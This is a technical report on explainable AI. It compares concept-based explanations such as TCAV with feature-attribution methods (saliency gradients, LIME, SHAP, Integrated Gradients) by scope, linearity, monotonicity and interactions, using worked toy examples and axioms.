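# Concept-based and feature-attribution explanations of neural networks compared by scope, linearity, monotonicity and interactions

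## Two kinds of explanation and four properties that separate them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, often many millions of them, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a network labelled one photograph "zebra" and another "horse". Researchers in a field called explainable AI (XAI) have therefore built methods that explain a network after it has been trained. This report compares two families of these methods. Feature attribution gives each part of one input (a pixel, a word, a table column) a score for its contribution to one prediction. Concept-based explanation uses human ideas such as "striped", which the analyst usually defines by collecting examples.

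Research on concept-based explanations and research on feature attribution have developed somewhat separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, excludes concept-based methods as a complementary line of research. Comparing the two kinds of explanation requires common terms, and this report mainly uses four properties: scope, linearity, monotonicity and interactions.

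### The network as a function

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a class score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 input numbers, three for each pixel. The network computes its scores in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it using learned weights, then applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and a list of *m* activations is a point, or vector, in *m*-dimensional space.

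Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, split the network at a chosen layer into two functions, one from the input to that layer's activations and one from those activations to the class scores. Their concept-based method works on the second function, while feature attribution usually works on the whole network, from pixels to class score.

Both families rely on the gradient, which is the list of the output's partial derivatives. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the gradient the natural analogue of those coefficients for a deep network. The analogy is limited because a deep network's gradient varies from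 input to input, while a linear model's is the same everywhere.

### One zebra photograph, explained twice

Suppose a network has labelled a photograph "zebra". A feature-attribution method returns a map the size of the photograph with a score at every pixel. In the early version from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the score is the size of the derivative of the zebra score with respect to that pixel, so the brightest pixels are those that need the least change to affect the zebra score the most. If the animal's flank is bright, the user knows where in this photograph the network is sensitive, but still has to guess whether the stripes, the outline of the belly or the contrast with the grass is responsible.

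Unlike the map, a concept-based explanation of the same network is about a named idea, such as stripes. The analyst collects pictures of striped things, finds a direction in a layer's activations that separates them from random pictures, and checks whether a small step in that direction raises the zebra score for photographs of zebras. Kim and colleagues call their version TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). It yields a single number for stripes and the class "zebra", which describes zebra photographs as a group and doesn't identify individual pixels.

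Kim and colleagues criticize attribution maps using two cat pictures. The ears are brighter on one map than on the other, which leaves unclear how important ears are to the class "cat". A person would have to go through the pictures one by one to draw a conclusion about the class. This criticism is fair if the question is about cats in general, but for a patient asking about a single scan, a summary over everybody's scans is less useful than an explanation of that scan.

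### Scope

Scope is the set of inputs for which an explanation is supposed to hold. It is a property of the explanation, not the network. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation at an input x* as a simple model that approximates the network well on a ball around x*, meaning all inputs within some distance *r*. It defines a global explanation as one that approximates the network well on a whole task-relevant region, for example every input on which people intend to use the network.

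So local and global explanations differ in how much they cover, and some fall in between. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) divide the inputs into regions where the same features matter and explain each region separately. An explanation of a class such as "zebra" is arguably in between too, because one class is only part of what a network does. But Kim and colleagues call TCAV global because it covers a whole class, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also lists it under global methods. Here, "global" will mean true of a whole class or of the whole model.

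Attribution is usually local and TCAV is usually global, but neither has to be. Analysts often average feature scores over a dataset to get a global ranking, and TCAV starts from a quantity that Kim and colleagues define for a single input.

Scope is also part of the field's usual taxonomy. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists it alongside model dependence, type of explanation and timing. Model-agnostic methods, including the popular attribution methods LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP, treat the network as a black box, changing its inputs and recording its outputs. Model-specific methods require information from inside the network. Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, requires derivatives, and TCAV requires both derivatives and a layer's activations.

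*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, separates models simple enough to interpret by design from post hoc methods, which people apply after training. Concept-based and feature-attribution explanations are both post hoc. Molnar adds that the categories overlap. For example, multiplying each coefficient of a linear regression by its feature's value and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, which textbooks normally class as a model-agnostic method.

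### Four things called "linear"

Discussions of both kinds of explanation use the word "linear", with four different meanings between them, and it is easy to switch meanings mid-argument without noticing.

A model that is **linear in its inputs** has the form f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the output by w₁, whatever the starting value of x₁. Deep networks are not linear over the whole input space, but Amoukou and Brunel note that a network built with ReLUs divides that space into regions and is linear, up to a constant, inside each one.

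*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, treats any explanation of a prediction as a small model. For many attribution methods, that model is g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is the feature's score. This explanation is additive, with one term per feature and no terms for combinations of features, even if the network is nonlinear.

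Integrated Gradients obeys the linearity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires the scores for a model a·f₁ + b·f₂ to be the same weighted sum of the scores for f₁ and f₂. For example, suppose f₁ = x₁x₂ and f₂ = x₁, the input is (1, 1), and the baseline, the reference input for comparison, is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ the scores ½ and ½ for f₁, and 1 and 0 for f₂. By the axiom, their scores for 2f₁ + f₂ must be 2 and 1, which add up to the model's output of 3. The axiom does not require the combined model to be linear in its inputs, and this one is not.

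According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "striped" corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, and an input is more striped the further its activations lie along that direction. A network can contain such directions even if it is highly nonlinear in its input pixels. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes a linearly separable concept, where a flat boundary divides examples with the concept from examples without it, from a concept with a consistent direction that someone could use to manipulate it. The first does not guarantee the second. TCAV derives its direction from this kind of boundary.

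| What is linear | What it requires | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant | The model |
| The explanation | The explanation is a sum of one term per feature | The explanation |
| The method (linearity axiom) | Scores add when models are added | The rule that produces explanations |
| The concept | The concept is one direction in a layer's activations | The model's internals, relative to the examples that define the concept |

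SHAP's explanations are weighted sums, but SHAP does not assume that the model is linear. Lundberg and Lee list model linearity as an optional assumption that makes the scores easier to compute, which may have contributed to the mistaken belief that SHAP requires it.

### Monotonicity

A model is monotonic in a feature if its output moves in only one direction as that feature increases and everything else stays fixed. For smooth models, this depends on the sign of a partial derivative. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) uses that sign to certify that a trained network is monotonic in a given input. The sign has to hold across the whole range in question, because the derivative at one input describes only very small changes from that input.

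Monotonicity matters to lenders because a credit model is hard to defend if a larger savings balance sometimes lowers an applicant's rating. Engineers can build monotonicity into a model. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes soft monotonicity, where training penalises violations, from hard monotonicity, where the architecture rules them out. With photographs, nobody expects the zebra score to be monotonic in the brightness of one pixel. It is more natural to expect the score to increase with a concept, such as stripes.

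*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) uses the term demand monotonicity for a related requirement on attribution methods. If a model's output never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature's value should not lower its attribution score. An attribution method can fail this requirement even when the model is monotonic.

### Interactions

Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For example, stripes might count heavily towards "zebra" on a body shaped like a horse and hardly at all on a shirt. For numeric features, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) defines an interaction as a mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂xⱼ∂xₖ that is nonzero over some appreciable part of the data. Without an interaction, the function is a sum of two functions, one that does not depend on xⱼ and one that does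 not depend on xₖ. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, which has no interaction until the term β₁₂x₁x₂ is added.

Interactions are a property of the model, but explanations differ in whether they can represent them separately. An additive explanation has no interaction term, so it includes the joint effect in the scores of single features. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) as an example. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, although the model and the prediction are the same. The even split also doesn't show whether the features interact. With the baseline (0, 0), the average ½x₁ + ½x₂ gets the same scores at (1, 1) as the product, but setting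 x₁ to zero reduces the product to 0 and the average only to ½.

A linear model is always monotonic in each input and never has interactions. A nonlinear model can also be monotonic and free of interactions, as x₁³ + x₂³ is. An interaction can make a model non-monotonic. For example, the product x₁x₂ rises with x₁ when x₂ is positive and falls when x₂ is negative. But if both inputs are always positive, the product is monotonic in each of them despite the interaction.

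### The 2017 grid

An early attempt to put several of these properties into one scheme came from Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017), in *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, an article for practitioners, many of them in regulated industries such as banking and insurance. They sort models by the kind of function the model has learned:

- Linear and monotonic functions, such as those from linear regression, change at a fixed rate in one direction, and a coefficient gives the rate.
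- Nonlinear and monotonic functions have no such coefficient but still move only one way as an input grows. That is usually enough for reason codes, the automatic statements that tell a rejected applicant what counted against them.
- Nonlinear and non-monotonic functions can rise and fall at varying rates. Most machine learning produces these, and typically the only standard measure available for them is a ranking of features by importance.

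Combining the three types with global and local scope gives six categories. Hall and colleagues mention a fourth type, linear and non-monotonic, but set it aside. No function strictly fits that description, because linear functions are always monotonic. Their example is a technique that joins linear pieces together, and by that looser usage a ReLU network would also belong to the omitted type.

Hall and colleagues' main claim about scope is that local explanations can be more accurate than global ones because small regions are more likely to be linear, monotonic or otherwise well behaved. This is mathematically sound, since a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval and a ReLU network divides its input space into regions where it is exactly linear. But they count as local a cluster of records, or a tenth of all records ranked by prediction, and a model can be quite nonlinear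 over regions that large. *GRANITE* (2026) pursues the same aim more carefully by choosing regions according to the model's behaviour, so that interactions within each region are small and different explanations come to agree.

The larger difficulty is that a well-behaved region helps only if the explanation stays inside it. Amoukou and Brunel take a model that uses x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is zero or below, and x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive. For an input with a negative x₆, small changes to x₃ do not affect the output. The Shapley value of x₃ is still generally nonzero, because the calculation averages over inputs where x₆ takes other values, some of them positive. They report that LIME has similar trouble identifying the locally important features. One can defend the Shapley value as part of a comparison with the model's average output, but then it no longer describes the small region on which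 the 2017 claim depends.

Global explanations are sometimes easier to find than local ones. A sufficient subset is a set of features that determines the prediction by itself, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that in neural networks the smallest global sufficient subset is computationally easier to find than the smallest local one. This result is about computational difficulty and does not affect the claim about accuracy.

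The rows of the grid classify the functions being explained, but a comparison of feature attribution with concept-based explanation must also classify the explanations. A SHAP explanation of one zebra photograph and a TCAV score for the class "zebra" fall in the same row because they explain the same network, and the grid distinguishes them only by scope. It doesn't record that SHAP adds up one term per feature while TCAV relies on a linear direction in a hidden layer.

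## The case for scoring input features, one prediction at a time

Every feature-attribution method returns one score per input feature, but the methods compute these scores differently, and the scores do not always measure the same thing. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2x₂ has an output of 9 + 2 = 11 to explain at the input (3, 1). Methods that need a baseline use (0, 0), where the output is 0. The model has no interactions, so they cannot cause any disagreement between methods.

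### The plain gradient

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman start with the example of a classifier whose class score is linear in the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion around a given image has the same form, with the gradient at that image in place of w. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the saliency map shows the largest of them in absolute value.

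The maps need no labels beyond the class labels from training. The three researchers also used them to guess where the object was, and entered the guesses in a 2013 localisation contest. Without training for localisation, they had an error of 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winner, who had trained for it, had an error of 29.9%.

For the toy model the partial derivatives are 2x₁ and 2, so the gradient at (3, 1) is (6, 2).

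The gradient describes the model only at the input itself, so it can miss a feature's contribution where the output has stopped changing. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. This problem, called saturation, also occurs where the function is nearly flat. In Sarpong and Commey's smooth version, 1 − e^(−5x), the output at x = 1 is 0.993 above its value at zero, but the gradient is only 0.034.

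### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no gradients. It fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the input:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. A vector z′ of ones and zeros records which parts are on.
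2. Switch off random subsets of the parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches, and run the network on each altered input z.
3. Give each altered input the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))². The coefficients φᵢ are the scores.

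Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by allowing at most K nonzero coefficients. They choose the K features with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those features by least squares.

In the toy model, turning a feature off sets it to zero. The four possible inputs have outputs 0, 9, 2 and 11, and 9z′₁ + 2z′₂ matches all four exactly. If the fit keeps both features, LIME gives (9, 2) however it weights the four inputs.

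A variant called C-LIME gives a different answer because it changes the inputs in another way. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes it as a linear fit to inputs with Gaussian noise added. If the noise in x₁ is ε, then x₁² becomes 9 + 6ε + ε². The ε² term is the same on both sides of the input, so it raises the fitted line without changing its slope, which is 6. C-LIME therefore gives (6, 2), the same as the gradient.

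### SHAP

SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With M features, the score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out feature *i*. The second bracket is the change that *i* makes when it joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before *i* in a random ordering. So the score is the average change in output when feature *i* arrives, over all the orders in which features could arrive.

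When absent features in the toy model take their baseline values, the output goes from 0 to 9 to 11 if x₁ is added first, and from 0 to 2 to 11 if x₂ is added first. In either order, x₁ changes the output by 9 and x₂ changes it by 2, so the SHAP values are (9, 2).

Most networks cannot run with a feature missing, so each absent feature needs a substitute value. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output over inputs that share the known values in S. This is hard to estimate, and they offer two simplifications. If the features are independent, values for the absent ones can come from the data regardless of the known values. If the model is also linear, the absent features can take their average values.

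These choices matter a great deal. Suppose half of the data consists of the input (0, 0) and the other half of (3, 1), so the average output is 5.5. Three common ways of filling in absent features, all of which Sarpong and Commey list, then give three sets of scores for the same prediction:

| What replaces an absent feature | v when only x₁ is known | v when only x₂ is known | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
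| Its value in the baseline (0, 0) | 9 | 2 | (9, 2) |
| A random value from the data | 10 | 6.5 | (4.5, 1) |
| A value from inputs that match the known feature | 11 | 11 | (2.75, 2.75) |

With matching inputs, x₁ and x₂ get equal scores because either one reveals the other, even though the model uses them very differently. Equal scores are reasonable if the goal is to measure what an observer can learn about the prediction from each feature. Random values from the data better show how the model uses each feature, but they require running it on inputs that never occur, such as (3, 0). The two options generally give the same scores only when the features are independent.

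The exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᴹ subsets, over a million for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead samples subsets and fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, with no penalty for complexity and with the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

for a subset of *s* features, where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset with one feature present or one missing gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression over all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. LIME's own weights do not, and Lundberg and Lee call them heuristic.

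### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by collecting gradients along the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature *i* is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes along it. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

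In the toy model the path is (3α, α). The slope in x₁ is 6α, which averages 3 along the path, and x₁ changes by 3, so its score is 9. The slope in x₂ is always 2, and x₂ changes by 1, so its score is 2. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope of ½ times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

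Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on the toy model but not on every function. They differ on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1 because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value with the same baseline gives each feature ½ because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

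### Slopes and contributions

For the toy model, the gradient and C-LIME give (6, 2), while SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the on/off version of LIME give (9, 2). Both results are correct. The 6 is a slope, the rate at which the output changes as x₁ moves away from 3, while the 9 is a contribution, the part of the output of 11 that is due to x₁ being 3 rather than 0.

Using a feature's slope in place of its contribution, or the reverse, leads to wrong predictions. If x₁ rises from 3 to 3.1, the output rises by 0.61. The slope predicts a rise of 0.6, while spreading the contribution evenly over the three units predicts 0.3. If x₁ drops to zero, the output falls by 9, which equals the contribution, but the slope times the distance gives 18. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a popular shortcut, gives (18, 2) here, which adds up to 20, although the output is 11.

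The slope and the contribution for x₂ are both 2 only because x₂ is one unit from its baseline. Even in a linear model, the two can rank features differently, because a feature with coefficient w has slope w but contributes w times its distance from the baseline.

### Completeness and the linearity axiom

Completeness requires that, for every model f and input x, the scores add up to the difference from the baseline:

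φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − f(x′).

When the comparison is with a distribution of inputs, the average output replaces f(x′). In symbols, with the same input and baseline throughout, the linearity axiom described earlier is

φᵢ(a·f₁ + b·f₂) = a·φᵢ(f₁) + b·φᵢ(f₂) for every feature *i*.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | Yes, until someone takes absolute values |
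| LIME | Only with Kernel SHAP's weights and no penalty | Yes for a plain weighted fit, no if Lasso selects the features |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes |

The table mostly follows Sarpong and Commey, who say that both the gradient and LIME satisfy linearity. The qualifications matter in practice because saliency maps usually show absolute values, and Lasso may select different features for a combined model than for its parts.

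Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain why Integrated Gradients has both properties. It obeys the linearity axiom because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. It is complete because the scores of all features add up to the integral of the output's total rate of change along the path, which equals the output at the end minus the output at the start. They also point out an exception, max(x₁, x₂) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the method gives no scores because the partial derivatives do not exist at any point.

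A third common axiom, called dummy, gives a score of zero to any feature that doesn't affect the model's output. Together, the three axioms determine the scores in the toy example. For the model x₁² alone, x₂ gets 0 by dummy, so x₁ must get all 9 by completeness. For 2x₂ alone, x₂ must get 2 by the same reasoning. By linearity, the scores for the sum are (9, 2), and any method that gives different scores breaks at least one of the axioms.

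### Reasons for one decision

A decision about one person calls for reasons that apply to that person. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's prediction that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this with what they know about medicine and the patient. Features that matter across all patients may not matter for this one, and vice versa.

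Attribution also needs no examples of concepts. This saves work and, more importantly, means the analyst does not have to guess in advance what the model might be using. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Few analysts would have thought to collect examples of an "email header" concept, but attribution scores every word in the text, including those nobody suspects.

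Third, axioms make the choice of method less arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a test that separated a bad explanation from a bad model. If scrambling the highest-scoring pixels lowers the class score, the explanation may be right, or the score may have dropped because the scrambled image is unlike the training data. Checking whether the scores fall inside a box around the object is no better, since a network may legitimately use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Completeness is also useful when the output number itself matters. For example, a customer whose insurance premium is above the baseline can see how the whole difference divides among the features.

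Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores for an additive explanation that meet three conditions: the explanation matches the model's output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same for every combination of the other features. The proof assumes that a method for filling in absent features has already been chosen, so it gives no reason to prefer any of the three sets of SHAP scores in the table above.

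Other researchers found counterexamples to the corresponding 2017 uniqueness argument for Integrated Gradients, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved new versions. They report that, for smooth models, if a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy, and gives no negative scores when the output never falls on the way from baseline to input, it must be an average over paths along which no feature reverses direction. Integrated Gradients uses one such path, the straight line, while the Shapley value with a fixed baseline averages over the paths that change one feature at a time. Both methods therefore satisfy these axioms, and more axioms are needed to single out the straight line. Among methods that use a single path of this kind, Integrated Gradients is the only one that gives features with the same role and values the same score and is unaffected by a change in a feature's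 units. The Shapley value also meets both conditions but averages over many paths, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

Scoring input features has limits, some of which its defenders acknowledge. Scores for parts cannot express a property of the whole. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no patch of the image is responsible and a concept such as "sepia" would explain the prediction better. If the model is very nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful, although LIME's error on its own samples can indicate the problem. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), someone who receives only a local explanation learns nothing tangible about the decision function unless they can also assume that the function is simple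 or robust. Satisfying the axioms does not guarantee a useful explanation either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to changes.

### Attribution as local function approximation

Han and colleagues unify eight attribution methods, including all four described here. Each method finds the linear model g that best approximates the network f on some set of inputs near x₀, by minimising the average of a loss ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ to the input. The methods differ in which changes they use and in whether g must match the network's outputs or its gradients.

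| Method | Inputs on which g imitates the network | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x₀ plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad (an average of gradients at noisy copies) | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | Points between zero and x₀ | Gradients |
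| LIME | x₀ with parts switched off, closer copies counting more | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | x₀ with parts switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

This explains why, in the toy example, methods that add noise to the input give slopes, while methods that scale the input down or switch parts of it off give contributions. Han and colleagues note that for a linear model with weights w, the noise-adding methods return w itself, and the others return each weight times its feature's value. The account does not cover Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT, two well-known methods for neural networks.

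By their no-free-lunch theorem, any explanation g that is accurate on one neighbourhood has a largest error of at least d(f, G) on some other neighbourhood, where d(f, G) is the worst-case error of the best linear model over all inputs. The proof finds an input where g does badly and builds a neighbourhood around it. In the toy model, the gradient corresponds to the linear model 6x₁ + 2x₂ − 9, whose error is (x₁ − 3)², or 0.01 at x₁ = 3.1 and 9 at x₁ = 0.

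The theorem only rules out a method that is best for every purpose. It does not imply that an explanation fails in the neighbourhood a user cares about, and it places no limit on explanations when the network is linear, because d(f, G) is then zero.

Han and colleagues tested this on two datasets, one of life expectancy by country and one of applications for home-equity credit. They explained 100 predictions from a life-expectancy network with three hidden layers and checked how well each method identified unimportant features. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the other contribution methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A researcher who compares methods by setting features to zero therefore favours contribution methods, perhaps unintentionally.

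They also propose a rule for choosing a method. If the network is a linear model, the explanation should recover that model. For continuous inputs, this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, or a version of Integrated Gradients that omits the multiplication by the input. In the toy example, that version gives (3, 2), the average slopes along the path. For binary inputs, the rule favours LIME, Kernel SHAP and similar methods.

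The rule is useful but partly circular, because it treats the weights of a linear model as the correct explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that practitioners regularly debug linear models by looking at each weight multiplied by its feature's value, and somebody who wants to know why an output is high has good reason to look at those products. Han and colleagues' stronger objection is that on/off methods for continuous inputs can miss what happens in between. If f(x) = sin x and the input is π, the output is zero whether the feature is on or off, so the feature scores zero even though the function rises to 1 between 0 and π.

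### A different starting point

That example is also a problem for the axioms. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that completeness and dummy determine the scores of any model that depends on one feature. The feature's score must be f(x) − f(x′), so every method that obeys both axioms must give x a score of zero for sin x at π with a baseline of zero. They consider this far too restrictive for axioms that look so harmless.

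A further result adds linearity as a third axiom. For a smooth model, any method that satisfies all three axioms gives scores equal to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus the scores of a remainder. If small changes to a model can cause only small changes in its scores, the second term is at most ½·L·M·d in size, where *d* is the number of features, M measures how curved the model is, and L measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model. For a nearly linear model, all these methods therefore give scores close to gradient times input, and they may share its faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images regardless of what the network has learned.

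How close they come depends on the curvature. In the toy model, the shortcut gives (18, 2) and the remainder contributes (−9, 0), so the resemblance is weak. The bound also does not apply to Integrated Gradients. For example, the model sin(n(x₁ − x₂))/n is a ripple of height 1/n, which vanishes as *n* grows. But everywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), its slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1, so its scores are also 1 and −1. A tiny change to a model can therefore change its Integrated Gradients scores a lot. For that method, the argument for a resemblance relies on earlier studies of ReLU networks, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite.

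Repairing the axioms is harder than it sounds. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness without a fixed baseline leads to a contradiction, and so do simple attempts to apply dummy only near the input. They keep the linearity axiom and drop the other two. In their place they begin with models so simple that people might agree on the right scores, and build up from there:

1. The simplest model outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features between 0 and 1, the box might be a < x₁ ≤ b and c < x₂ ≤ d.
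2. The analyst decides what each feature scores for such a box. One option gives x₁ the score d − c if it lies between *a* and *b*, and zero otherwise. If the box covers nearly the whole range of x₂, then being inside depends mostly on x₁, which gets most of the credit.
3. A grid of small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output there, approximates any continuous model. By linearity, the scores of the boxes add up to scores for the approximation.
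4. As the boxes shrink, the sum becomes an integral, φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ,ₓ(y), where the measure μⱼ,ₓ says how much each region of inputs counts towards the score of feature *j*.

Choosing an attribution method then means choosing a measure for each feature. With the option in step 2, the score of x₁ is the model's average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies over its whole range, which is partial dependence, a much older technique. Other measures average over absent features differently, and one recovers the coefficients of a linear model. For ReLU networks, the integral that gives the score becomes a sum over the regions where the network is linear. Each region contributes the network's output at the region's centre of mass, multiplied by the region's weight. The same formula covers decision trees and random forests.

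This freedom has a drawback, which can be seen in the toy model. Let x₁ range evenly from 0 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1. The average output is 10 with x₁ fixed at 3, and 5 with x₂ fixed at 1. Used as scores, these averages add up to 15, which is neither the output nor its difference from any obvious baseline. Worse, for the model 2x₂ alone, x₁ would score 1 although the model ignores it. Subtracting the model's average output from every score fixes this. The framework allows the subtraction, because measures can have negative weights, but does not require it, so an analyst who thinks that ignored features should score zero has to add that condition back.

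The framework also requires that models which are nearly equal everywhere get nearly equal scores. The ripple shows that Integrated Gradients fails this requirement, and the plain gradient fails it for the same reason. SHAP with a fixed baseline meets it, since its scores are weighted sums of outputs. The framework therefore does not support all the methods that the old axioms were meant to justify, and the choice to be argued over is now which measure to use, rather than which axioms to accept. Taimeskhanov and Garreau begin to choose the measure by optimisation. For linear models, they work out which measures give high scores to all the important features, but this requires knowing those features beforehand.

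## The case for testing concepts across a whole class

A pixel map is little help to an engineer who suspects that an image classifier associates aprons with women. The map highlights regions of one picture, but being female is not a region, and the suspicion is about aprons in general. TCAV was designed for questions of this kind.

### Two vector spaces

Kim and colleagues treat the state of a network as a point in a vector space Eₘ, whose basis vectors correspond to input features and activations. They place human thinking in a different space, Eₕ, whose basis vectors correspond to concepts such as "striped" or "curly", and nobody has a full list of these concepts. An interpretation is a function g from Eₘ to Eₕ. If g is linear, they call it linear interpretability. They accept that g may fail for some of Eₘ and can never cover all of Eₕ.

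A pixel map describes a prediction in terms of Eₘ, the space of input features and neural activations, and leaves the user to translate it into concepts. Kim and colleagues also object that local explanations of two pictures from the same class can contradict each other, which lowers trust. This objection is fairly weak, because a network may use the ears in one cat picture and the whiskers in another, in which case both maps are right. Their complaint that users cannot choose the concept is harder to answer, since a pixel map gives users no way to specify a hypothesis such as "gender matters here".

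One reason to make g linear is that an analyst can learn a linear map from a few dozen examples. Another is experimental evidence that classes become more linearly separable in deeper layers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer's activations to predict the image's class. The last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the activations just before it towards linear separability. Training does not directly reward separability in the middle layers, but in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 94% at an early layer to 31% near the output.

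These probes predicted the classes the network had learned to recognise, which do not include "striped", so an analyst has to check separability again for every concept and layer. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

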